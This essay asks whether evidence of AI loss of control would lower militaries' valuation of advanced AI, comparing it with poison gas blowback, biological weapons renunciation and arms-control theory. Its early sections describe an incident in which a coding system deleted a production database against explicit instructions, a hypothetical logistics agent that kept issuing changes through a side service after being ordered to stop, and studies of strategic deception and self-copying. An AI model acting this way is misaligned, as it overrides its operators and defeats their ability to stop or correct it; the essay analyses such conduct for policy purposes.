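# Would Loss-of-Control Risk Make Advanced AI Less Useful to Militaries?

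## The argument from poison gas to advanced AI

Arms control means states limiting the weapons they build and use, through treaties or less formal understandings. It has worked for some weapons and failed for others, and the reasons help in considering whether credible evidence that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems may not stay under their owners' control would make them less useful to militaries, and restraint therefore easier. The question draws on a comparison with poison gas, which in the First World War sometimes drifted back onto the soldiers who had released it, as at Loos in 1915. Partly for that reason, armies came to think poorly of gas, and states have since banned it.

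The *military utility* of a weapon is how much its owner expects it to help win wars or deter enemies, compared with the alternatives and after subtracting its costs and dangers to the owner. A very lethal weapon can still have low utility if something else does the job better or if the weapon kills the people firing it. *Blowback* is harm that a weapon does to the side that uses it. *Restraint* is a state's decision, alone or by agreement with others, not to develop, field or use a capability.

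### What losing control means

*Loss of control*, the AI counterpart to the drifting cloud, occurs when an AI system acts outside what its owners authorised and they cannot stop or correct it in time. It ranges from a brief, contained episode to a permanent loss. People in the field disagree on where it begins. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date".

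Even the two most widely backed definitions of loss of control can classify the same incident differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any case in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a real case in which a coding system deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident was a loss of control under the European definition but not under the Safety Report's, because the users easily regained control.

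Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control events into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the case they have in mind is human extinction. Detailed thinking about the upper degrees is scarce. In 130 works, Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of lost control, and only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the outcome's economic cost.

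Loss of control can result from an ordinary malfunction or from *misalignment*, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because other safeguards may hold the system in check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Safety Report's distinction between active loss, in which a system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss, in which people hand over decisions because of competitive pressure or trust until nobody can follow them well enough to intervene. Gas has no counterpart to passive loss, which might happen to an army without any single identifiable incident.

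Stix and colleagues found that in US defence documents, "loss of control" can mean an adversary seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the theft of information, a mishap in air combat, or interference with command and control. An officer who hears the phrase may well think of an enemy hijacking the system, which is a reason to improve security but not to reject the system. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, offers a definition closer to military practice. Under this definition, control has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission requires.

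In the article's hypothetical example, an operator finds that a logistics system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but an *agent* (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The failure is that the agent kept acting after the order to stop, and nobody has to show that it meant to disobey. The article distinguishes this failure from two related cases. In the first, a system exceeds its authority but operators contain it. In the second, the system's records are too poor to show whether this failure occurred. The second case is perhaps the awkward one for a commander, who can always keep using the system on the grounds that nobody has proved anything is wrong.

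### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* is the most useful account of the arms-control half of the argument. It draws on cases ranging from the papal bans on the crossbow to the treaty on cluster munitions. They argue that arms control is the exception and that its success depends on desirability and feasibility.

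Desirability is a weapon's perceived military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Value is high when a weapon is effective, reaches targets that nothing else can reach, or gives a decisive edge on the battlefield. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, an inability to tell civilians from soldiers, and effects that destabilise relations between states or the political order at home. Once states have struck a bargain, they keep to it mostly because they fear retaliation in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas only after declaring that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991 and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

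Feasibility depends on clarity, compliance, verification and the number of states involved. Simple rules last longer than complicated ones. A complete ban on a weapon has generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit it in some circumstances, such as the old limits on submarines and bombing. States must be able to check on one another, by inspection or through their own intelligence services, and an agreement has a better chance if it needs fewer states. States must also be able to keep the rule themselves, and accidents can make this difficult. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War sparing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended.

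That episode weakens the hope for AI. Militaries that doubt they can control their AI systems have a reason to want limits, but they also have a reason to doubt that anyone could keep to limits on how those systems behave in war. An AI system that broke a rule by accident could end an agreement, just as the stray bombers did. A ban on building or fielding the system would not have this weakness.

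Lamberth and Scharre's best illustration of desirability is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet global nuclear disarmament is out of reach, while almost every state has renounced chemical weapons and only pariahs occasionally use them. The difference is that nuclear weapons have more military value. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

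Danger to the owner is not on the scheme's list of what makes a weapon horrible, so blowback matters only by lowering the weapon's military value. This makes the gas comparison attractive to anyone who wants limits on military AI, because evidence of lost control would count directly against AI's military value. Campaigners against a weapon usually try to make it look more horrible, but the nuclear case suggests that this achieves little when the value is high enough.

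The conclusion does not mean that only useless weapons can be banned. Scharre and Lamberth warn against that reading in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of the argument published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They accept that effectiveness is probably the most important obstacle to a ban, as Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had both found in earlier studies. But gas still had some military value, because the threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks, which slow them down, narrow their vision and spoil their aim. Most states have given it up anyway, because of the suffering it causes and because the enemy would retaliate in kind. So the military value of AI would only have to fall far enough for other considerations to outweigh it.

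Nobody can say in advance how far that is, and the starting point is high. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many militaries regard AI as "game-changing". Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She looks to chemical weapons for lessons in regulation but denies that AI is technically comparable to them, because inspectors can count and destroy a chemical agent, whereas AI is a family of techniques, much of it civilian in origin. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could pass an inspection and then update its software. Lower military value would not solve this verification problem, though it might make states more willing to accept intrusive solutions.

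### Four steps, each of which can fail

The argument from gas to AI runs as follows.

1. Credible evidence appears that advanced AI may escape its owners' control.
2. Militaries believe the evidence.
3. They lower their estimate of the military utility of such systems.
4. The lower estimate makes mutual restraint acceptable.

The evidence is already disputed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself, and judged the risk "weakly plausible". They state explicitly that this rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the studies put AI systems in artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The systems also dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the assessment does not cover the incidents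 of 2026, in which agents exceeded their permissions on the live internet. Some of the gap in the evidence may be permanent, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run. A military that waits for conclusive proof may therefore get it only from an accident.

Evidence of the risk will not automatically make people believe in it. The confusion over terms makes this harder, and Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" loosely for minor events will come to look like crying wolf. Lamberth and Scharre write that people who expect AI to be superhumanly precise and reliable will also find it harder to believe that some uses of it are dangerous, whether or not that expectation has any basis. They think perceptions will become more accurate as militaries field real systems. By then, however, militaries may already rely on those systems,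 and states have found it easier to ban weapons they do not yet rely on.

The analogy with gas is weakest at the step from believing in the risk to lowering the estimate of AI's military usefulness. Militaries that are unsure of a new technology's benefits and harms tend to keep the option of using it. The possible benefit is also larger than anything gas offered. Some expect *superintelligence*, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking, to give its owner a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist. A general might accept that such a system is dangerous, take the danger into account, and still estimate its usefulness as very high.

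Even a low estimate of AI's military utility might not produce an agreement. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. A lower estimate of AI's utility could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. That would be progress, but each side would still need assurance that the other would hold back.

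Each step depends on the one before, so doubts accumulate. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. That is the chance of restraint by this route only. States might also limit military AI because they find some uses abhorrent or destabilising, or because they fear reprisal, and none of these reasons requires a loss of control.

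### What an owner can do about a dangerous weapon

The argument also assumes that an owner who discovers a danger will consider giving up the weapon. The owner could instead repair it, restrict its use, or carry on as before.

Repair means changing the weapon to reduce the danger. The designers of Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, set it to shut down after a certain time. Restriction means leaving the weapon unchanged but limiting the conditions under which it is used. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for an enemy and killed both crewmen. The US Army then ordered its Patriots off automatic mode, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). One unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died. Carrying on means keeping the weapon and accepting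 the danger. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal after accidentally dropping two bombs on North Carolina, neither of which detonated. It also protected its weapons with safeguards, and owners often combine responses in this way.

According to the 2022 CNAS report, Germany unilaterally gave up its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one. The bayonet's serrated edge was meant for cutting wood but reportedly caused dreadful wounds. The danger to German soldiers came from the enemy's anger rather than from the blade itself, so this is blowback only in a loose sense. Germany also lost almost nothing by giving up the weapon, since an army can saw wood and stab people with other tools.

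Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore gives militaries reason to renounce it only to the extent that fixing it or restricting its use looks inadequate. A military that expects its engineers to fix the problem within a year or two can accept all the evidence without lowering its estimate of the weapon's long-run value.

### Who suffers when control fails

The argument depends heavily on who is harmed when a weapon fails. *Private harm* falls only on the side that built or used the weapon, as when gas blows back into the trench it came from and the men in the opposite trench are unhurt. *Shared harm* falls on both the owner and its rivals, as when a germ escapes from one country's weapons laboratory and starts an epidemic there and in a rival country.

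The 2022 CNAS report describes the desire for arms control as a balance between wanting to keep a weapon and wanting to deny it to adversaries. Harm that falls only on the weapon's user weakens only the wish to keep it. If a rival's gas is harming only the rival's own troops, a state has no reason to negotiate an end to its use. When an accident would harm both sides, each has an interest in restraining the other. The gas analogy may therefore be too pessimistic about arms control for AI, since a severe enough loss of control would also harm other countries.

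But shared harm makes restraint by one side alone less attractive. An army that gives up gas no longer risks gassing its own troops, whatever its enemies do. A state that gives up a dangerous kind of AI loses whatever advantage its own system offered and remains exposed to failures of everyone else's, so it needs the others to stop as well. Whether the harm is private or shared depends partly on the degree of lost control. A logistics agent that misdirects its own army's shipments does private harm, a strict loss of control does shared harm by definition, and the cases in between could be either.

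### Danzig's warning to the US military

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the point about shared harm in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (May 2018), written for the American national security community. He accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority over every potential adversary but argued that superiority is not the same as security.

Danzig reasoned from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks that complex, opaque, new and interactive technologies produce accidents, unforeseen effects and openings for sabotage, so the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. The usual case for superiority is that it deters attacks, but deterrence cannot prevent accidents. Other countries also copy each innovation, often with lower safety standards and less money to meet them, and the pathogens, AI systems or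 computer viruses they release by mistake "could become as much our problem as theirs." He concluded that progress towards superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody can reliably estimate.

He had little faith in the standard reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop" and approve important decisions. Modern commanders see the battle through screens, and if machines supply all the information, the human who approves a decision provides little independent check. He told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence."

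In terms of the four steps, Danzig accepted that control would fail, and told a military audience so, but he did not lower his estimate of what these technologies were worth or say that the United States should want them less. He asked instead for better planning for accidents, for designs that fail gracefully, and for work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans, norms and treaties. The closest his report comes to a test for renouncing a technology is a checklist it reproduces, which the director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used before starting new programmes. One question on it is, if others leaked, stole or copied the technology, "would we regret having developed it?" That question concerns a capable rival rather than a runaway machine, but it at least allows for the answer yes.

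Scharre drew a similar lesson in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that countries that rush to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents. He added that the real threat would come from humans and that there was no need to fear a robot uprising.

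## Poison gas in the First World War and after

Gas blew back on the armies that released it in the First World War, but armies that had gassed their own men went on to use far more of it during the war. There is better evidence that armies lost interest in gas during the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe built up large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield. Their reasons had little to do with the risk of gas blowing back.

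### Waiting for the wind

Early in the war Germany and France fired irritant chemicals in ordinary munitions, which held too little to affect more than a small patch of ground. The German chemist Fritz Haber proposed that soldiers instead carry steel cylinders of liquefied chlorine into the front trench, lay pipes over the parapet, wait for a breeze towards the enemy and open the valves. The chlorine would turn at once into a heavy vapour that rolled along the ground and sank into dugouts that artillery could not reach. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the first volume of a study of chemical and biological (CB) warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says Haber "relied entirely on the atmosphere" to carry the gas across.

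Cylinders, the method most likely to gas the people using it, also fell outside the pre-war ban on poison gas, which covered only gas released from projectiles. The first large German attack was therefore technically allowable, as Lamberth and Scharre point out.

The attack then depended on the wind. A strong wind thinned the gas until it was harmless, and in nearly still air the cloud stayed in place or drifted in any direction. At Ypres, in Belgium, German troops had dug in enough cylinders for a trial by mid-February 1915. They waited so long for a suitable wind that they set up a second battery on another stretch of the front, where one seemed more likely. The order to attack came on 9 April, but the wind wasn't suitable until 22 April. During the wait, shellfire hit some of the cylinders, and the historian Simon Jones records that the escaping gas killed three German soldiers.

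When the attack finally came, it opened a gap of eight or nine kilometres in the Allied line. The German infantry nervously followed the cloud for a few hundred yards and dug in as darkness fell. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who had seen the attack mainly as a diversion, had no reserves ready to send through. An attack that might come that day or a fortnight later was hard to fit into a larger plan. SIPRI lists this uncertainty among the reasons front-line commanders disliked cylinders. The others were the labour of carrying thousands of them forward at night and the fear of keeping lethal chemicals in their own trenches.

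Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, one of the German commanders, worried that the Allies would get more use out of gas clouds than Germany would, because the prevailing winds on the Western Front blow from the west. He was right. Of roughly 220 cloud attacks during the war, the British made 150, the Germans 50 and the French 20.

### Loos, September 1915

The British had condemned the German use of gas, and their cabinet met several times before it approved using gas in return. They used it at Loos in northern France, in an offensive that the French had demanded. Sir Douglas Haig, commander of the attacking army, had doubts about the place and the timing. A successful trial of chlorine in August changed his mind about what was possible, and he concluded that the attack "ought not to be launched except with the aid of gas". His plan now needed a wind to carry the gas toward the German lines,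 but he could not simply wait for one because the date of the battle depended on the French.

Charles Foulkes, the commander of the new gas companies, planned to release about 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders. (*The Battle of Loos, 1915*, an online account, gives 140 tons and 5,100 cylinders.) On the morning of 25 September he wrote in his diary that the air was almost calm, "very unfavourable for a gas attack but the battle could not be postponed". Some of the engineers at the cylinders warned against opening them. Hubert Gough, one of the two corps commanders in the main attack, overruled them.

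On the right of the attack, the gas worked roughly as Haig had hoped. It drifted towards the village of Loos and helped two divisions into the German trenches, and the British held the village soon after eight o'clock. Elsewhere the gas moved slowly, changed direction and lingered around the British lines, and leaking pipes and poorly trained crews made matters worse. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* quotes a second lieutenant who told his fiancée that he could see no more than ten yards and could not find his landmarks.

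Loos is the standard example of blowback, and the damage was modest by the standards of 1915. In the first three days, the British army's own gas injured 2,639 of its soldiers and killed seven. The British suffered about 59,000 casualties in the three-week battle, so gas that blew back or leaked caused less than one in twenty of them and almost none of the deaths. The British lost the battle for other reasons. The National Army Museum attributes the heavy losses of the first day to uncut barbed wire, and the failure to exploit the breakthrough to poor supply and communications and late reinforcements.

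In October British headquarters admitted in a memorandum that the troops had "a certain amount of doubt and misgiving" about gas. It proposed to restore their confidence by telling them about the Germans the gas had killed in cellars and dugouts, some without a wound on them. The failures at Loos forced the commander-in-chief, Sir John French, to resign, and Haig, who had insisted on using the gas, replaced him.

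### Hulluch, April 1916

Seven months later the Germans had a much deadlier accident at Hulluch, a mile north of Loos. They had dug in some 7,400 cylinders along three kilometres of front, this time filled with a mixture of chlorine and the more poisonous phosgene. On 27 April they released about half of them. One regiment cancelled its release because the wind might have carried the gas over a neighbouring German division.

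On 29 April the wind was again poor, but higher command ordered the same regiment to release its gas despite the protests of local officers. The cloud moved slowly as far as the British third line, wavered there and came back. The specialists at the cylinders could not shut them off in time. Many German soldiers had no masks on, and others ran to the rear through the gas while the British shot at them.

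That regiment had 286 gas casualties, of whom 163 died, according to the British official history. Records for other German units are incomplete. A diary taken from a German prisoner puts the gas casualties of his whole division at 1,600, while a French intelligence summary gave 1,100 casualties of every kind. The British had 1,260 gas casualties over the three days, of whom 338 died, so the Germans may well have gassed about as many of their own men as British.

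At both Loos and Hulluch, the attacking army's own specialists warned commanders before the release that the wind was wrong, and in each case a senior commander went ahead because the plan required gas that day. These cases give reason to doubt that evidence of danger will restrain militaries in their use of AI.

### More gas, released further away

Armies used more gas after 1915, which suggests that blowback did not lower its value very much. They also put a great deal of effort into releasing it away from their own trenches. According to SIPRI, weapons designers decided that they had more to gain by reducing the dependence on weather than by exploiting it.

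The British fitted rubber connections to stop the leaks that had injured men at Loos. They also had a new mortar, first used in that battle, which could throw bombs holding three to four kilograms of gas up to a kilometre. In the winter of 1916–17 Captain William Livens developed a crude tube, dug into the ground, that threw a whole drum of gas to burst over the enemy. From the Battle of Arras in April 1917 the British fired thousands of these projectors. They took a long time to dig in, but because they released the gas over the enemy's lines, a change of wind now mainly endangered the enemy.

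Artillery shells eventually became the main means of delivering gas, accounting for about 85 per cent of all the toxic gas used in the war and a similar share of the gas casualties. They were accurate, suited many tactical purposes and put the gunner's own side at less risk if the weather changed. The armies made gas safer for themselves by adopting the method that the pre-war ban forbade. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35 per cent of French, 25 per cent of British and 20 per cent of American.

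The British even kept using cylinders, but changed how they used them. In 1918 Foulkes's men loaded cylinders onto railway wagons, pulled the infantry out of the front line and set off thousands of cylinders at once by electric detonator. They made ten such attacks. SIPRI records plans for an attack that would have released about 5,800 tons of gas from 200,000 cylinders, nearly forty times the quantity planned for Loos.

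The early accidents did little to deter commanders from using gas. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It burned and blistered skin through clothing, so a mask gave only partial protection, and it caused 77 per cent of British gas casualties from then until the end of the war. After seeing 1,400 gassed men in April 1918, General Henry Rawlinson wrote to Winston Churchill, then Minister of Munitions, to ask when his own guns would have mustard gas, complaining that his soldiers felt at a disadvantage without it.

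Mustard gas also made gas dangerous to its user again, though more slowly. It lingered on the ground for days, so an army that fired it ahead of an advance had to cross the contaminated ground or go around it. The Germans found it most useful in retreat, to deny ground to attackers. Better delivery could not solve this problem, because the gas was designed to linger.

Historians still disagree about what gas achieved. L. F. Haber, Fritz Haber's son, judged it a failure in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986) because it was unpredictable and masks blunted its effects. Foulkes believed it might have been decisive in 1919, but he had spent the war in charge of it, and later historians have found him too trusting of prisoners' stories. The rising tonnage shows that armies still thought gas worth the trouble after the accidents of 1915 and 1916, but it does not settle whether gas was effective, since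 each side may have been firing it mainly because the other did.

### Why the stocks stayed unused in Europe

When war began in September 1939, most people expected gas to be used. Over the war the United States accumulated about 135,000 tons of chemical agent and Germany about 70,000, by SIPRI's figures, but nobody used any of it in combat in Europe. If blowback is to support the argument about AI, it should help explain why the gas went unused.

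In *Chemical Warfare*, the American army officer Frederic Brown (1968) examined the political, military, economic and psychological restraints on the use of gas between 1919 and 1945. Much of the later debate starts from this study. The biologist Matthew Meselson (1969), in his review *Why Not Poison?*, quotes its main conclusion that the military's own lack of interest kept the question from ever reaching civilian leaders.

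Brown's officers disliked gas mainly because it was a burden. It "substituted for nothing", so armies had to carry it on top of their existing supplies. Soldiers in a gassed area still had to eat, sleep and give orders, and they also had to find out whether the ground was poisoned. Decontaminating one mile of road was a huge task. Gas frightened many more men than it hurt, and commanders needed large numbers of military police to keep men at the front. Some of these problems would come from an army's own gas and some from the enemy's, but the source made little difference to a supply officer.

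But Brown thought that an army that could use gas alone would certainly have gained from it. Once the enemy replied with gas, "the game did not appear worth the candle." This judgement is about two armies using gas on each other, where the harm that matters most comes from the enemy's gas and only a small part comes from drift from an army's own cylinders.

Fear of retaliation also fits the pattern of where gas was used. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China from 1937, and Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, all against opponents with little ability to respond in kind. Gas is no safer for its user when the enemy cannot retaliate with it. If danger from their own gas had been the main restraint, Italy and Japan should have held back too.

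In the autumn of 1944, Robert Ley, a senior Nazi and a chemist by training, urged Albert Speer, the armaments minister, to persuade Hitler to use the new nerve gases, which only Germany had. Joseph Goebbels also wanted to use them. Hitler raised the idea at a conference, but nobody supported him. Speer believed that the generals feared the consequences, and he testified at Nuremberg that he had warned Hitler it would be folly to start a gas war while the Allies had air superiority. Speer was on trial for his life and had every reason to present himself as the man who prevented a gas war, but the military logic was sound, because Allied bombers could have reached any German city.

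Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why gas went unused, however. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States could have used gas against Japan with no risk to Europe and little to American territory, though Japan might still have retaliated against China or American troops. American losses on Iwo Jima had been heavy, and gas seemed well suited to attacking soldiers dug into caves. In June, staff officers proposed a sustained gas bombardment of the Japanese home islands, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the question with the other chiefs. They delayed, and by the time they might have decided, the United States had the atomic bomb. Brown blames twenty years of indifference, which had left American stocks, plans and thinking unready for anything but retaliation.

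Unreadiness mattered because starting a gas war takes a great deal of gas. For the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, American planners wanted 32,000 tons of chemical munitions just to retaliate for sixty days, and they estimated that striking first would take four times as much. Germany had the biggest stock in Europe in 1939, but SIPRI notes that much of it was in bulk storage. The German army was winning its invasions of Poland and France without gas, and SIPRI notes that it also lacked the protective equipment to start a gas war during them.

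*Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay by a military historian, argues that armies gave up gas because it was not effective enough. Modern armies win by moving fast, and gas slows everyone down, including the side that fired it. A mask and suit also protect a soldier from gas for less than the price of his rifle, while nothing he can wear will stop a large bomb. The essay doubts that fear of retaliation held anyone back in so savage a war, and suggests that Stalin would not have spared the Germans outside Moscow a weapon that worked. This explains well why gas was unattractive to an army on the move. It is less convincing about defenders, who benefit from ground that nobody can cross, and about fighting in the caves of the Pacific. The essay's view of what Stalin would have done is also a guess.

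Officers' attitudes and public revulsion are harder to separate. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. He argued that a military's organisational culture, meaning its settled idea of how to fight a war, explains restraint better than strategic advantage or the strength of international rules. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), gave more weight to stigma. Moral protest against crossbows, firearms and submarines faded as militaries adopted them, but protest against gas lasted.

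President Franklin Roosevelt shared the stigma against gas, and he announced in 1943 that the United States would never use it first. Brown thought that Roosevelt's personal opposition discouraged military planners from raising the subject until he died. According to the official history of the US Chemical Warfare Service, however, military leaders would have argued with him if they had seriously doubted the policy. Both accounts could be partly right, since few ambitious officers will spend a career preparing a weapon that the president has promised not to use first.

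Blowback therefore played only a small part in keeping gas out of use. Even if gas had never drifted the wrong way, it would still have brought retaliation, burdened supply lines and repelled the public, and European armies would probably still have kept it in storage. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Drifting gas did help give the weapon its early reputation as a nuisance, which probably contributed to the indifference that Brown describes, but this effect was indirect and hardly decisive.

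This changes the comparison with AI. Gas became unattractive mainly because, if both armies used it, their gains would cancel out and both would be worse off. It is far from clear that the same would be true of advanced AI, since each side might expect to gain from having the better system. The importance of professional opinion does carry over. Meselson thought some of Brown's judgements were badly argued, but he accepted the central point and concluded from it that people who want to limit a weapon should address the officers who would have to use it as well as the politicians.

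### Binary munitions

By the 1960s the American stockpile contained nerve agents, and the danger to the owner now came from storage and testing rather than use in battle. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve agent test. The next year a leak at an American base on Okinawa made more than twenty people ill. These accidents badly embarrassed the army, and President Richard Nixon halted the production of chemical weapons in 1969.

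The army's remedy was the binary shell. An ordinary nerve-agent shell is lethal from the day the factory fills it, whereas a binary shell holds two less dangerous chemicals in separate containers that combine into nerve agent only after the gun has fired. Crews could store and ship one container separately and insert it shortly before use, so an accident in a warehouse or on a train would release chemicals far less deadly than nerve agent.

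Congress refused for years to pay for production of the new nerve-gas shells, which were safer to own. It finally agreed in 1985, on terms that included destroying the older stockpile. Factories began making the shells in 1987 but stopped in 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to end production and destroy most of their chemical weapons. By then the Cold War was ending, and nuclear weapons had long since replaced chemical weapons as a deterrent.

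## Other weapons that endangered their owners

Gas is one of several weapons that could harm the side that owned them. Governments have also had to decide what to do about germs that might spread past their target, smoke from nuclear strikes that might cool the attacker's own farmland, mines that nobody can control once they are laid, and satellite wreckage that stays in orbit for years. In one of these cases a great power gave up the weapon entirely, and it had other reasons for doing so.

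### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 the United States gave up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He announced the decision in the next sentence, which began with "Therefore", so by his own account he gave up these weapons because nobody could be sure of controlling them. He limited future work to defence, such as immunisation, told the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks, and backed a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

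His officials had given him other reasons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review in April because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. The White House ordered one in May, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) summarised its findings in October. The staff called germ weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even to a large target area, and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility".

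Poor control was only part of the case for that conclusion. Even a disease that stayed exactly where its owner put it would have had two other drawbacks. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, it would probably have added nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done. It would also have been slow to use in retaliation, because a country attacked with germs would have to notice the attack, deliver its own germs, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. To the NSC staff, agents that only made people ill seemed useful only against an unprepared enemy with no means of escalating.

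Officials also disagreed about how serious the control problem was. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full report of the review, lists uncertain control over the affected area as an argument against keeping a lethal arsenal. According to a footnote, however, tests so far suggested that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack, though the user would need large safety zones. The arguments for keeping a lethal arsenal were that it might deter others, would take too long to rebuild in a crisis, and would cost very little to keep as a hedge.

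Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, partly because the programme was small. It cost about $36 million a year, compared with a proposed $172 million for chemical warfare. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices for spreading germs and no missiles to carry them, so the United States could hardly have used biological weapons on a large scale without spending more.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were the only likely dissenters. The NSC summary records that the defence secretary's office recommended research for defence only and that all other agencies agreed, with "except JCS" added by hand. So the low opinion of the weapon came mainly from civilians, and the most senior officers may never have shared it.

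Scientists had supplied much of the case. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers and describes how Meselson gave studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. That summer, the president's science advisers had also recommended that the country renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Nixon saw political credit in the decision as well. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger stress to the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

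The decision to renounce biological weapons looks odder because the United States kept chemical weapons after the same review, despite their worse record of accidents. The accidents that had alarmed the public, the sheep deaths in Utah and the leak on Okinawa, involved nerve agents. Yet the defence secretary's office recommended keeping enough chemical weapons to retaliate and developing the safer binary shell, and Nixon renounced only their first use. The most obvious difference is that officials could still describe a military use for nerve gas, which was to force an enemy who used gas to fight in masks and heavy clothing too.

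#### Was the danger real?

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, thought Nixon's stated reasons were "demonstrably false". In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a popular history of the American programme, he pointed to years of field trials in which germs had behaved fairly predictably in many kinds of weather. In 1964, for example, a bomber over the Pacific released bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest test of the series, a cloud 32 miles long stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. Tucker added that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so none could have started a global plague.

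He was right about the arsenal, but Nixon had spoken of biological warfare in general, and other countries could choose contagious germs. A disease can also spread without passing between people. Mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis, one of the American agents, and it can circulate among horses. Trials over open ocean could not have revealed much about this kind of spread. Perhaps American officers could predict where a cloud would go better than Nixon implied, but nobody could be sure what a disease would do after it arrived.

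Tucker offered two explanations of his own. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap answer to the nuclear arsenal, and renouncing them was a way to signal, misleadingly, that they were not worth the effort. Nixon may also have wanted to deflect criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon. Neither explanation appears in the review's arguments over a lethal arsenal, and Tucker presents the Vietnam motive only as likely. If he is right about the signal to poorer countries, a government that already has a strong deterrent may have reason to exaggerate a weapon's uselessness, so its public statement that a weapon is uncontrollable would be weak evidence of what it believes.

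Not every part of the American government complied, either. A Senate committee learned in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

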